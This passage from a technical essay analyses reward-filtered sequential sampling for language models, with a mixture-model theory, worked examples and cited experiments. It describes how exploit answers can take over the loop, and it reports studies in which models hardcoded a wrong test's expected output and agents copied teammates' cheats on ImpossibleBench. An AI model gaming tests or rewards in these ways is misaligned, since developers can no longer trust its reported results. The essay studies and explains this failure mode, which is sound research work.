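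A second version of the algorithm adds a *burn-in*. It samples from the bare prompt until $m$ answers have reached the threshold, then adds those answers to the prompt. The first $m$ kept answers are therefore independent of each other. Without a burn-in, the first kept answer influences which answers are kept next, so an early mistake by the reward model matters more. The main theorem is about the version with a burn-in, but the experiments didn't use one.

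### The language model as a mixture

The theory starts from a simplified picture of pretraining. Suppose the training text consists of sequences, each with one question and many answers to it, and a single source wrote all the answers in a sequence. One source might be concise and another elaborate. Each source is a reference policy $\pi^\tau$ and contributed a share $p_\tau$ of the data. A language model that has learned such data perfectly will, given a history $h$, answer question $x$ according to

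$$\pi_{\text{LLM}}(y\mid h)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid h)\,\pi^\tau(y\mid x)$$

This is a weighted average of the sources. The weight $P(\tau\mid h)$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that source $\tau$ wrote the answers in the history. When the history is empty, the weights are the shares $p_\tau$. Each answer in the prompt moves weight toward the sources that were more likely to write it.

The training sequences in this picture contain no scores, so the language model treats the answers in its prompt as samples of somebody's writing, with no information about whether they are good. The filter alone determines which source the prompt resembles, and the language model does not correct the filter's errors.

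Real language models fit this picture only roughly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a bound on how far a pretrained model falls short of the ideal Bayesian predictor. Experiments have been less favourable. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested models on dice rolls and bell-shaped distributions whose parameters changed over time. The models updated approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes but discounted older evidence by a constant factor. Some forgetting makes sense when the parameters change. If models also forget when nothing has changed, the total evidence from kept answers levels off as more are added. With a discount of one half per answer, for example, any number of kept answers counts for less than two undiscounted ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language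 models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt.

The loop can work without exact Bayesian updating, though. It mainly needs answers in the prompt to make similar answers more likely.

### Coverage and the number of draws

The number of draws a method needs depends on *coverage*, which compares the language model with a target policy that gives the desired answers. Coverage is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the language model, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives the single best answer, coverage is one divided by the language model's probability of that answer, so it is 1,000 for an answer that turns up once in a thousand draws. Despite the name, a larger number means the model covers the target worse.

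The bounds use a close relative of coverage that ignores a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target's probability. For a single best answer $y^*$ it is

$$M_{\text{LLM}}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{LLM}}(y^*\mid x)}$$

Best-of-n comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the target's reward after about $M_{\text{LLM}}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws. No other parallel method can do much better in general, because each one requires at least $M_{\text{LLM}}$ draws on some problems to reach an error of $\varepsilon$.

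Sequential methods can change the prompt between draws, which changes the weights in the mixture. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so no history can make the best answer $y^*$ more likely than it is under $\tau^*$, the source that gives it most often. The lower bound for sequential methods is therefore $M_{\tau^*}$, the same quantity with $\pi^{\tau^*}$ in place of the mixture. It is smaller than the parallel bound, $M_{\text{LLM}}$, unless all the sources give $y^*$ equally often. The mixture gives $y^*$ at least $p_{\tau^*}$ times the probability that $\tau^*$ does, so the parallel bound is at most $1/p_{\tau^*}$ times as large as the sequential one.

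For example, suppose a careful source wrote a tenth of the data and gives the best answer to some hard question 1% of the time. A careless source wrote the rest and gives that answer 0.01% of the time. The language model then gives the best answer with probability 0.109%. Best-of-n needs 2,747 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing it, while sampling from the careful source alone would take 299.

The loop has to find the careful source using only the scores. The main theorem assumes that every answer above the threshold is more likely under the best source than under any other, by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the identifiability margin. The burn-in then needs

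$$m=\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,p_{\tau^*}}$$

kept answers. If a fresh answer reaches the threshold with probability $q$, collecting them takes about $\bar n=m/q$ draws. Yu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the loop comes within $4\varepsilon$ of the target after

$$n=\begin{cases}M_{\text{LLM}} & \text{if } M_{\text{LLM}}\le\bar n\\[4pt] M_{\tau^*}+\sqrt{\bar n\,(M_{\text{LLM}}-M_{\tau^*})} & \text{if } M_{\text{LLM}}>\bar n\end{cases}$$

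draws. The first case covers easy questions, where best-of-n would find the answer before the burn-in is over and the loop has no advantage. The second covers hard questions. The square root comes from a loose step in the proof. Counting the draws before and after the burn-in separately gives about $\bar n+M_{\tau^*}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is smaller when the question is very hard.

In the example, suppose 2% of fresh answers reach the threshold, and each of those is at least ten times as likely under the careful source. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, three kept answers are enough. Collecting them takes 150 draws on average, and putting them in the prompt moves more than 99% of the weight to the careful source. About 300 further draws then give a 95% chance of getting the best answer, for a total of roughly 450 draws instead of 2,747.

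For small enough errors, the version without a burn-in needs a number of draws of the same order. Nobody knows the right threshold, the margin or the shares of the sources for a real question, so we can't use the theorem to set the loop's parameters.

A more serious limit here is that Yu and colleagues measure success with the same reward that the filter uses. The theorem guarantees a high proxy reward, but whether the true reward is also high depends on how accurately the reward model scores the top answers. Errors on those answers also cause problems for best-of-n.

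### Tests on mathematics and science questions

The experiments used problems with checkable answers, so accuracy could serve as the true reward. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking (0.6 billion), wrote the answers. Four of the five benchmarks were mathematical: MATH500, with 500 competition-style problems; 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC); and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), with 30 problems each. The fifth was GPQA-Diamond, with 198 science questions. An 8-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which rates every step of a solution, scored the answers. Yu and colleagues used its rating of the last step as each answer's score.

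Because prompts have a maximum length, the history held only the three most recent kept answers, which may be fewer than the theorem requires. If the kept answers in the example were only twice as likely under the careful source, the burn-in would need eight of them.

Over five repetitions of each experiment, the filtered loop did better than best-of-n and unfiltered history with both models. With more draws, its lead held or widened on MATH500 and AIME 2024, while the other methods gradually caught up on the other three benchmarks. MATH500 is the most informative of the five. An AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and repeating an experiment doesn't reduce the effect of which problems happened to be included.

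Yu and colleagues also split the MATH500 results at 128 draws by difficulty. Unfiltered history did slightly worse than best-of-n on the three easier levels and much better on the two hardest. The filtered loop did best on all five. It also did best when the team stopped every method as soon as best-of-n finished. That comparison depends on the hardware, because the loop must finish each answer before starting the next, while a system with enough processors could run all of best-of-n's draws at once.

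In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, however, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent sampling outperformed unfiltered history on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. On the programming problems the gap narrowed but did not close when both methods picked their final answer by best-of-n.

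The models explored less, and this mattered more than the length of the prompt, since 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote independently had an average similarity of 0.88 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.96 for programs it wrote after reading its previous attempt. In one chain of attempts at an AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's eighth solution repeated the seventh almost word for word, including the wrong answer 147 (the correct one is 735). The filtered loop relies on this tendency to copy, and the filter is meant to ensure that the answers in the prompt are worth copying.

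It is less clear that the loop's gains come from the mechanism in the theory. In the mixture model, the language model infers from the kept answers which source to imitate. The prompt in the main experiments contained nearly the opposite instruction, which was to criticise the previous solutions briefly, since they might contain errors, and then write a corrected solution from scratch. Best-of-n had no earlier solutions to criticise, so the criticism alone could explain part of the loop's lead over it. Yu and colleagues checked this on MATH500 with a more neutral prompt for all three methods, and the filtered loop still came first. But the neutral prompt still included a warning that the earlier solutions might be wrong and an instruction to write one from scratch. The results are good evidence that filtered history raises accuracy on these problems, but much weaker evidence that it does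 so by helping the model infer which source to imitate.

### The threshold and the top three

The threshold was 0.97 for MATH500 and between 0.90 and 0.95 for the other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues do not report choosing these values on separate problems, so tuning may have contributed to the lead. It probably contributed little on MATH500, because a range of thresholds worked about equally well there. The table shows how many of the 500 questions had three, two, one or no kept answers in the prompt after 128 draws with the 4-billion-parameter model.

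| Threshold γ | Three kept | Two kept | One kept | None kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 418 | 27 | 39 | 16 | noticeably lower |
| 0.93 | 399 | 44 | 38 | 19 | about the best |
| 0.95 | 391 | 46 | 39 | 24 | about the best |
| 0.97 | 383 | 50 | 41 | 26 | about the best |
| 0.99 | 332 | 75 | 64 | 29 | noticeably lower |

Yu and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.90 to poor answers getting through, and the drop at 0.99 to the loop rejecting most answers and so turning into best-of-n. But even at 0.99, two thirds of the questions ended with a full window, and only three more questions had an empty one than at 0.97. If rejection does cause the drop at 0.99, it must do so mostly by delaying the first kept answers, so that more of the 128 draws come from the bare prompt.

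A developer could avoid setting a threshold by always keeping the three highest-scoring answers so far. In a comparison on MATH500, this did worse than a fixed threshold at every budget, especially with few draws. On a hard problem, the top three answers may all be wrong, and this method puts them in the prompt anyway, whereas a threshold can exclude all three if their scores are too low. But a threshold doesn't exclude wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.

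### A wrong reward inside the loop

Yu and colleagues repeated the MATH500 experiment with an *outcome reward model*, AceMath-7B-RM, which rates only the complete answer. The filtered loop was still the best of the three methods, but accuracy dropped slightly at large budgets. They suspect over-optimisation of the reward but did not test this.

They also warn that if the reward model is mis-specified, the loop would keep answers that exploit its errors and steer later answers toward them, in the extreme case leading to inference-time reward hacking. They mention cautious reward estimates and a separate threshold for each question as possible remedies. They did not test the loop with a deliberately faulty reward model and leave that to future work.

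Yu and colleagues plot the loop's score against the number of draws for one MATH500 question, about redistributing gold coins among bags. The score rises overall, with small dips, but the curve could look the same if the loop were getting better at exploiting the reward model, so watching the scores would not reveal the problem.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, propose a different improvement on best-of-n, with a similar limitation. Their method samples several partial answers, tries a few completions of each, and uses the highest scores to predict which partial answer could lead to the best result. It then uses the remaining draws to complete that one. With the same compute, it reaches higher rewards than best-of-n, but they also use the reward to measure success. If the reward model is mis-specified, a more efficient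 search may simply be quicker to find answers that exploit its errors.

In the mixture model, as with the best answer, no history can make exploit answers more common than they are under the source that writes them most often. Suppose one source contributed 2% of the data and writes exploit answers half the time, and no other source writes any. Then 1% of first draws are exploit answers, and the loop can raise their share to at most 50%. In idealised repeated rounds of best-of-n, by contrast, the share of answers that outscore all others approaches 100%. A real language model may exceed the mixture model's limit because it can copy an answer from its prompt almost word for word, as Qwen3-14B did.

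Best-of-n and the loop both return the highest-scoring answer, so either method fails if it draws an exploit answer that outscores everything else. The loop can also fail on exploit answers that score lower than correct ones. Suppose exploit answers score 0.96, correct answers score 0.99 and the threshold is 0.95. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if it draws at least one. In the loop, three exploit answers may fill the window first and make correct answers much rarer in the remaining draws.

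Loops without a reward model already get stuck in this way. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that feed earlier answers back to the model, using three models and three benchmarks. Within the first four rounds, 53.8% of runs entered an *attractor*, a set of answers that the method is unlikely to leave. Among pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had one attractor with only wrong answers and another that included a correct one. At least 7.7% of attractors were therefore wrong even though the same model could have reached a correct answer. Switching at random between different models reduced early trapping by 21 percentage points on average, but it also made runs more likely to abandon correct answers.

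A similar pattern appeared in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where five recent models played text games with deliberate loopholes. Once a model had cheated, it tended to cheat again in later games if its memory carried over.

The closest experiment with deliberately wrong feedback comes from programming. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, had models write a program and revise it over several turns, each time in response to a test it had failed, and some of these tests were wrong. In one example, the first program passed all 16 hidden tests, which were correct, but failed two wrong ones. After seeing one of the wrong tests, the model changed the program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models gave up correct programs in this way, sometimes by writing the wrong test's expected output directly into the code. Training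 on examples with wrong tests made this less common but did not eliminate it. The experiments show how easily wrong feedback can displace a correct answer. They do not show how quickly a reward filter would compound the error, because the error reached the model as a failed test and no filter chose which programs stayed in the prompt.

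## When the kept answers identify the right reference policy

The filtered loop saves draws only if the answers it keeps shift the language model's weight to the reference policy that gives the best answer most often. Yu and colleagues guarantee this with an assumption about every answer that passes the filter. If the reward model scores exploit answers highly, the assumption can fail, or it can hold for the wrong policy. In the second case, the loop learns to imitate the wrong policy, as the theorem predicts.

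### The margin condition

For a question $x$, $\tau^*$ is again the reference policy that most often gives the highest-scoring answer, here written $a^*$. The assumption is that there are a threshold $\gamma^*$ below the top score and a margin $\Delta>0$ such that every answer $a$ scoring at least $\gamma^*$ satisfies

$$\ln \pi^{\tau^*}(a\mid x)-\max_{\tau\neq\tau^*}\ln \pi^{\tau}(a\mid x)\;\ge\;\Delta$$

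Here $\Delta$ is the identifiability margin. For example, a margin of $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ means the best policy is at least five times as likely as any other to generate each answer that passes.

The condition requires a positive margin on every passing answer, so it can easily fail even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose one policy is concise and another elaborate, and each gives correct answers in its own style a higher probability than the other policy does. If correct answers in both styles pass, neither policy has a positive margin on all of them. This failure is harmless because either policy would be an acceptable choice.

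Short answers also limit the margin. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a policy that always writes the right letter is only four times as likely to write it as a policy that guesses at random, so the margin is at most $\ln 4$. A page of reasoning can distinguish the two policies much better.

### From the margin to the posterior

Suppose the loop has kept $k$ answers. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each policy is proportional to its share of the training data times the probability that it would write those $k$ answers. Each kept answer is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $\tau^*$, so every other policy loses at least that factor relative to $\tau^*$ each time:

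$$\frac{P(\tau\mid h)}{P(\tau^*\mid h)}\;\le\;\frac{p_\tau}{p_{\tau^*}}\,e^{-k\Delta}$$

Now add this up over all the other policies. Their shares sum to less than 1, so the odds against $\tau^*$ are at most $e^{-k\Delta}/p$, where $p$ is short for $p_{\tau^*}$. This gives

$$P(\tau^*\mid h)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\Delta}/p}$$

The weight reaches $1-\varepsilon$ whenever $e^{-k\Delta}/p\le\varepsilon$, because $1/(1+\varepsilon)>1-\varepsilon$. Solving for $k$ gives the burn-in formula from the previous section, $m=\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,p}$.

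If the best policy wrote a tenth of the data, the margin is $\ln 5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, then $m=\ln 200/\ln 5\approx 3.3$. The loop therefore needs four kept answers, but the prompts in the experiments could hold only three. The guaranteed weight is 33% after one kept answer, 71% after two, 93% after three and 98% after four.

The share $p$ matters much less than the margin. If the best policy had written a hundredth of the data, five kept answers would be enough. If it had written a tenth of it but were only 1.5 times as likely as the others to write each passing answer, the loop would need 14 kept answers.

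The margin and the share also determine how much the loop can gain, and the gain is largest when the best policy is rare and easy to recognise. On the bare prompt, the language model's probability of writing any given passing answer is at most $p+(1-p)e^{-\Delta}$ times the best policy's. In the example this factor is 0.28, so moving all the weight to the best policy makes every passing answer at least 3.6 times as likely. Yu and colleagues give the factor as the larger of $p$ and $e^{-\Delta}$, which would be 0.2. This overstates the guaranteed gain, though never by more than a factor of two.

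### A gap in the case for the margin

Yu and colleagues call the assumption mild and offer a sufficient condition for it. They suppose that an *embedding* maps each answer to a point in space, and they require three things:

- The reward is smooth at the best answer $a^*$, as a function of the embedding.
- The log-probability of an answer under each reference policy changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance.
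- The best policy has a margin greater than $\Delta$ at $a^*$ itself.

The proof starts from the claim that any answer scoring close enough to the top must be close to $a^*$. The log-probabilities change little near $a^*$, so the margin there is at least half its value at $a^*$. A high enough threshold would therefore admit only answers with a positive margin.

The step about log-probabilities is sound, but the claim it starts from doesn't follow from the three conditions. Smoothness at $a^*$ means that answers near $a^*$ have scores near the top, but the proof relies on the converse, that answers with scores near the top are near $a^*$. For example, suppose answers lie along a line, with the best answer at position 0 scoring 1. The score falls smoothly on both sides, then rises to a second peak at position 10, where an exploit answer scores 0.999. All three conditions can hold here, yet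 a threshold of 0.95 admits the answers around both peaks, and a policy that games the reward model may write the exploit answer 30 times as often as the best policy does.

The proof would work if we also assumed that, for any given distance, answers farther than that from $a^*$ score below the top score by at least some fixed gap. But this comes close to assuming that there are no high-scoring exploit answers, so it doesn't reassure a developer who is worried about them.

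The proposition's conclusion is still true, but for a less interesting reason. Yu and colleagues assume a finite set of possible answers and a unique highest-scoring answer, so a threshold between the two highest scores keeps only $a^*$, which has the required margin by the third condition. In the example, the threshold would have to be above 0.999.

A threshold that only $a^*$ passes makes the loop useless, because the first kept answer is already the answer the loop is meant to find. A fresh answer from the bare prompt passes with probability $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a^*\mid x)$, so by the bound on the number of draws, the burn-in takes at least as long as solving the problem by best-of-n. The loop is worthwhile only with a lower threshold, which also lets in distant exploit answers.

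### Confidence in the wrong policy

In the theorem, "best" means best by score. If the highest-scoring answer cites a source that does not exist, $\tau^*$ is the policy most likely to invent that citation. The margin condition may still hold for this policy, and if it does, each additional kept answer makes the language model more confident in it.

A filter that passes both good answers and exploit answers is probably more common. In a constructed example, a careful policy generated 90% of the training data and a gaming policy generated the other 10%.

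| | Careful policy | Gaming policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 90% | 10% |
| Good answers (pass the filter) | 10% | 2% |
| Exploit answers (pass the filter) | 1% | 30% |
| Other answers (fail the filter) | 89% | 68% |

No policy has a positive margin on all passing answers. A good answer is five times as likely under the careful policy, and an exploit answer is 30 times as likely under the gaming policy. Bayes' rule gives the following weights.

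| Kept answers in the prompt | Weight on the gaming policy | Next draw is good | Next draw is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| One good | 0.02 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| One exploit | 0.77 | 3.8% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 0.40 | 6.8% | 12.6% |
| Two exploits | 0.99 | 2.1% | 29.7% |

For instance, one exploit answer multiplies the odds of the gaming policy by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, giving it a weight of $30/39\approx 0.77$. The careful policy's large share of the data does little to prevent this. About 30% of the answers that pass on the bare prompt are exploit answers, so about 30% of runs go wrong at the first kept answer.

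Both outcomes reinforce themselves. When nearly all the weight is on the careful policy, 10 out of 11 kept answers are good, and each good answer divides the odds of the gaming policy by 5. Each exploit multiplies those odds by 30, but the log odds still fall by an average of 1.15 per kept answer. When nearly all the weight is on the gaming policy, 15 out of 16 kept answers are exploits, and the log odds rise by an average of 3.09 per kept answer. A run therefore settles on one policy or the other, and the first few kept answers strongly influence which one.

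When the prompt can hold every kept answer, roughly 40% of runs settle on the gaming policy, although it produced only a tenth of the data. A burn-in of three answers doesn't reduce this share, because 30% of the answers it collects are still exploits, and one exploit outweighs two good answers.

If the prompt holds only the last three kept answers, early answers eventually stop affecting the loop, so it can leave either state, but it leaves the careful state much more easily. In a very long run, about 88% of the prompts would contain two or three exploit answers.

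### How filtering shifts the weights

In the example, an exploit answer is strong evidence of the gaming policy. But the loop would favour policies whose answers often pass the filter even if an individual answer gave no evidence of which policy produced it, because the language model does not account for the answers that the filter removed.

Let $w_\tau$ be the current weight of a policy and $q_\tau$ the probability that one of its answers passes. The overall pass rate is then $Q=\sum_\tau w_\tau q_\tau$. The next kept answer is $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid h)/Q$, and it changes the weight of policy $\tau$ to $w_\tau\pi^\tau(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid h)$. Averaging over all answers that pass gives

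$$\mathbb{E}[w_\tau^{\text{new}}]=\sum_{a\text{ passes}}\frac{\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid h)}{Q}\cdot\frac{w_\tau\,\pi^\tau(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid h)}=w_\tau\,\frac{q_\tau}{Q}$$

Policies that pass more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it. In the example, the gaming policy passes 32% of the time and the careful policy 11%. The gaming policy's average weight rises from 0.10 to 0.24 after the first kept answer.

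Without a filter, every answer passes, so $q_\tau=Q=1$ and the average weight doesn't change. This is expected, since a model gets no new information about the question from its own samples. With a filter, the new information comes from the reward model. The drift makes the loop work if the reward model's scores are right, but moves it toward the exploit answers if they are wrong.

Suppose two policies have the same distribution over passing answers, but one passes 20% of the time and the other 10%. Someone who knew about the filter and saw only the kept answers would learn nothing about which policy wrote them. A model that ignores the filter doubles the odds of the first policy with each kept answer, because each passing answer is twice as likely under the first policy as under the second. Five kept answers therefore multiply the odds by 32.

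A model could correct for the filter by dividing each policy's probability for an answer by that policy's pass rate. In the example with exploits, one kept exploit answer would then raise the gaming policy's weight to 0.53 instead of 0.77. The correction can't fully solve the problem, because exploit answers are in fact more typical of the gaming policy.

### What kept answers cannot reveal

Some differences between policies don't affect the kept answers. Two policies might write the same passing answers with the same probabilities, 10% of the time in total. When they have no good answer, the first writes that it doesn't know, and the second writes a fabricated answer that scores just below the threshold. Every kept answer is equally likely under both policies, so their relative weights never change, however many answers the loop keeps. The margin condition excludes this case because the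 margin is zero. The difference may not matter much within the loop, but a developer who reused the finished prompt without the filter could get either kind of failure and couldn't tell from the kept answers which to expect.

Someone who has only the kept answers also can't tell whether the policy or the filter is to blame for the exploits among them. In the constructed example, about 94% of kept answers are exploits once the loop has settled on the gaming policy. The careful policy would produce exactly the same mixture of kept answers if the filter passed every exploit but only one good answer in 150.

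The same problem arises with softer forms of selection. Under the exponentially tilted distribution, the log-probability of a selected answer is

$$\ln\pi(a)=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\lambda r(a)-\ln Z$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Selected answers reveal only the sum of the first two terms. Suppose 60% of the selected answers are long. The reference policy may write long and short answers equally often while the reward favours long ones, or it may write 60% long answers while the reward is indifferent.

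This ambiguity is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula of the same form, with the long-run value of an action in place of the reward. Its method requires specifying the reference policy, for example as a uniform or bell-shaped distribution, before recovering the reward.

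A sample of unselected answers can take the place of this assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study reward models trained on pairs in which the preferred answer is the winner of a best-of-n selection. If the other answer in each pair is an independent draw from the reference policy, they prove that the trained reward is, up to a constant for each prompt,

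$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This reward ranks all answers in the same order as the reward used for selection, although nobody observes that reward directly. The gaps between scores depend on $n$. For an answer at percentile $u$, the learned reward is $(n-1)\ln u$ plus a constant, so a larger $n$ widens the gaps.

Developers usually take the rejected answer from the same pool as the winner. The exact formula doesn't hold in that case, but Pukdee and colleagues show that reward models with bounded scores approach it as $n$ grows. Either way, training recovers the ranking used to select the winners, so if that ranking came from a faulty proxy, the new reward model learns the faulty ranking.

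A developer running the filtered loop should therefore keep the rejected answers and their scores, so that they can see how often each kind of answer came up before filtering. The loop already scores all $n$ answers, so keeping this record takes almost no extra work.

### Do language models update like Bayesian mixtures?

All of this assumes that a language model weighs the reference policies by Bayes' rule. The idea goes back to Xie and colleagues, who in 2021 explained *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as implicit Bayesian inference. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), they showed that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models (a simple kind of sequence generator) infers which member of the mixture the prompt comes from. The result requires the members to be distinguishable enough, a requirement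 similar to the margin condition. It does not show that ordinary prompts make real language models behave this way.

Experiments with models trained for the purpose mostly support the theory. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes "Bayesian wind tunnels", controlled tasks for which researchers can calculate the correct posterior. The predictions of small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, came close to it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) examined models trained on mixtures of tasks in three settings and found that they act like a weighted average of Bayesian predictors, with weights that follow the posterior. These are the conditions that the mixture model describes, so the agreement is encouraging. But a commercial language model's training data doesn't come with a short list of sources, and later training changes the model further.

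Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested general-purpose models in a setting that resembles the loop without a filter. They used the *martingale property*, which says that if the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian model that extends the data with its own samples must, on average, make the same predictions afterwards as before. They gave models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT a series of random outcomes, let them continue it, and checked whether the predictions drifted.

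When the prompt contained 50 yes-or-no outcomes and the models generated 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from that range were more frequent when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown in the main test clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that used sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

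Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination", because a model's own output changes its later predictions. They note that small errors add up over a long continuation. If a model had a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the probability of at least one departure in 100 steps would be 63%. In the filtered loop, this drift would add to the drift caused by the filter, and it would not necessarily improve the answers. However, the models are now old, and random numbers are very different from solutions to a mathematics problem.

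The test also relied on samples, which makes it hard to tell changes in a model's predictions from chance. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead measures the model's probabilities directly and tracks them as the model conditions on its own outputs. Adding a reward filter to this set-up would directly measure how quickly the filter shifts the weights.

Another difference is that the order of the kept answers doesn't affect the weights in the mixture model. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models weighted evidence by its position in the prompt, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which found models to be Bayesian only on average over different orders of the same examples. Each run of the loop has only one order, so two runs that keep the same good answer and the same exploit answer in different orders could end up with different weights.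 The mixture model gives the gaming policy a weight of 0.40 in both.

The most relevant evidence for the loop comes from persona experiments in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 questions about whether it would make a given statement, each with an answer that fitted a persona. The five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. All were improbable for the model at first, partly because developers train models to suppress such behaviour.

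The probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts when evidence accumulates for an initially improbable source. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the model's internal activations toward or away from each persona, which moved the curve as a change in the prior would. Their formula predicted the model's behaviour at intervention strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

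The evidence added up more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes, though. After $N$ examples, the log-odds had risen in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ fitted to the data, instead of $N$. If the same holds for kept answers, the burn-in formula becomes

$$m=\left(\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,p}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With an illustrative value of $\alpha=0.5$, the earlier example needs 11 kept answers instead of four. In the two-policy example, two exploit answers would raise the weight of the gaming policy to 0.93 instead of 0.99. This discounting lets the evidence keep growing, unlike forgetting by a constant factor per answer, so a long enough prompt still moves nearly all the weight.

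These experiments are good evidence that examples in a prompt can bring out a source of behaviour that was improbable at the start, and that the change can be sudden. They are weaker evidence for the exact numbers, because each answer was only yes or no and every example pointed to the same persona, whereas the loop may keep a mixture of good and exploit answers. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

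Newer models can apply Bayes' rule very well when they reason about it explicitly. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify a protein in fictional worlds from the results of experiments, given all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, models were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments, but recent open models came close to it when they reasoned. Gemma-4-31B did as well as a Bayesian program at choosing the experiments and identifying the protein. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it approximated the posterior well once it could run code.

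The tests asked models to state their beliefs, and a model that states the right posterior doesn't necessarily sample its answers in those proportions. Stated beliefs can also be inconsistent with each other. When Filbry and colleagues asked related forecasting questions in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in one out of 30. The loop is closer to the separate chats, because it draws each answer in a separate call with its own history, but the theorem assumes that the distributions in all these calls come from one coherent model.

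Better reasoning could also make the mixture model less accurate for the loop. The mixture model assumes that the language model continues the kept answers as text, but a reasoning model can check them instead, especially when the prompt warns that earlier solutions may contain errors, as it did in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. If the reasoning model finds the error in an exploit answer, that answer need not make further exploits more likely, but if it misses the error, the answer keeps its influence. The exploit answers most likely to stay in the prompt are those that both the reward model and the language model fail to catch.

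## Agents and programs that build on accepted cheats

AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps) often read one another's accepted answers, whereas a model in the filtered loop reads its own. If the check that accepts the agents' work is faulty, their shared record can fill with exploit answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how such a record affects the agents that read it next.

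### A test that correct code fails

Vaid used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a public collection in which each problem's visible test file contains one wrong expected value, so every correct program fails one test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong value for that input.

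An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, and no correct program can pass, so almost every accepted submission is a cheat. A learned reward model is rarely this bad, since it usually gives good answers high scores too. The agents could also read the tests and see what would satisfy them, whereas a model in the filtered loop cannot see how the reward model works.

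In team conditions, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with the labels. The instructions often included an *acceptance sentence*, stating that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Cheats were counted using a detector that flagged suspicious code and language models that reviewed every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others. The models were not given the experimental condition.

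The study has 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The first 14 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The last three repeated the main conditions with four other OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5, and one of those three experiments also included two small open models. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range of results, which leaves little room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The one exception is the pooled analysis, which came later.

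### From no accepted cheats to three

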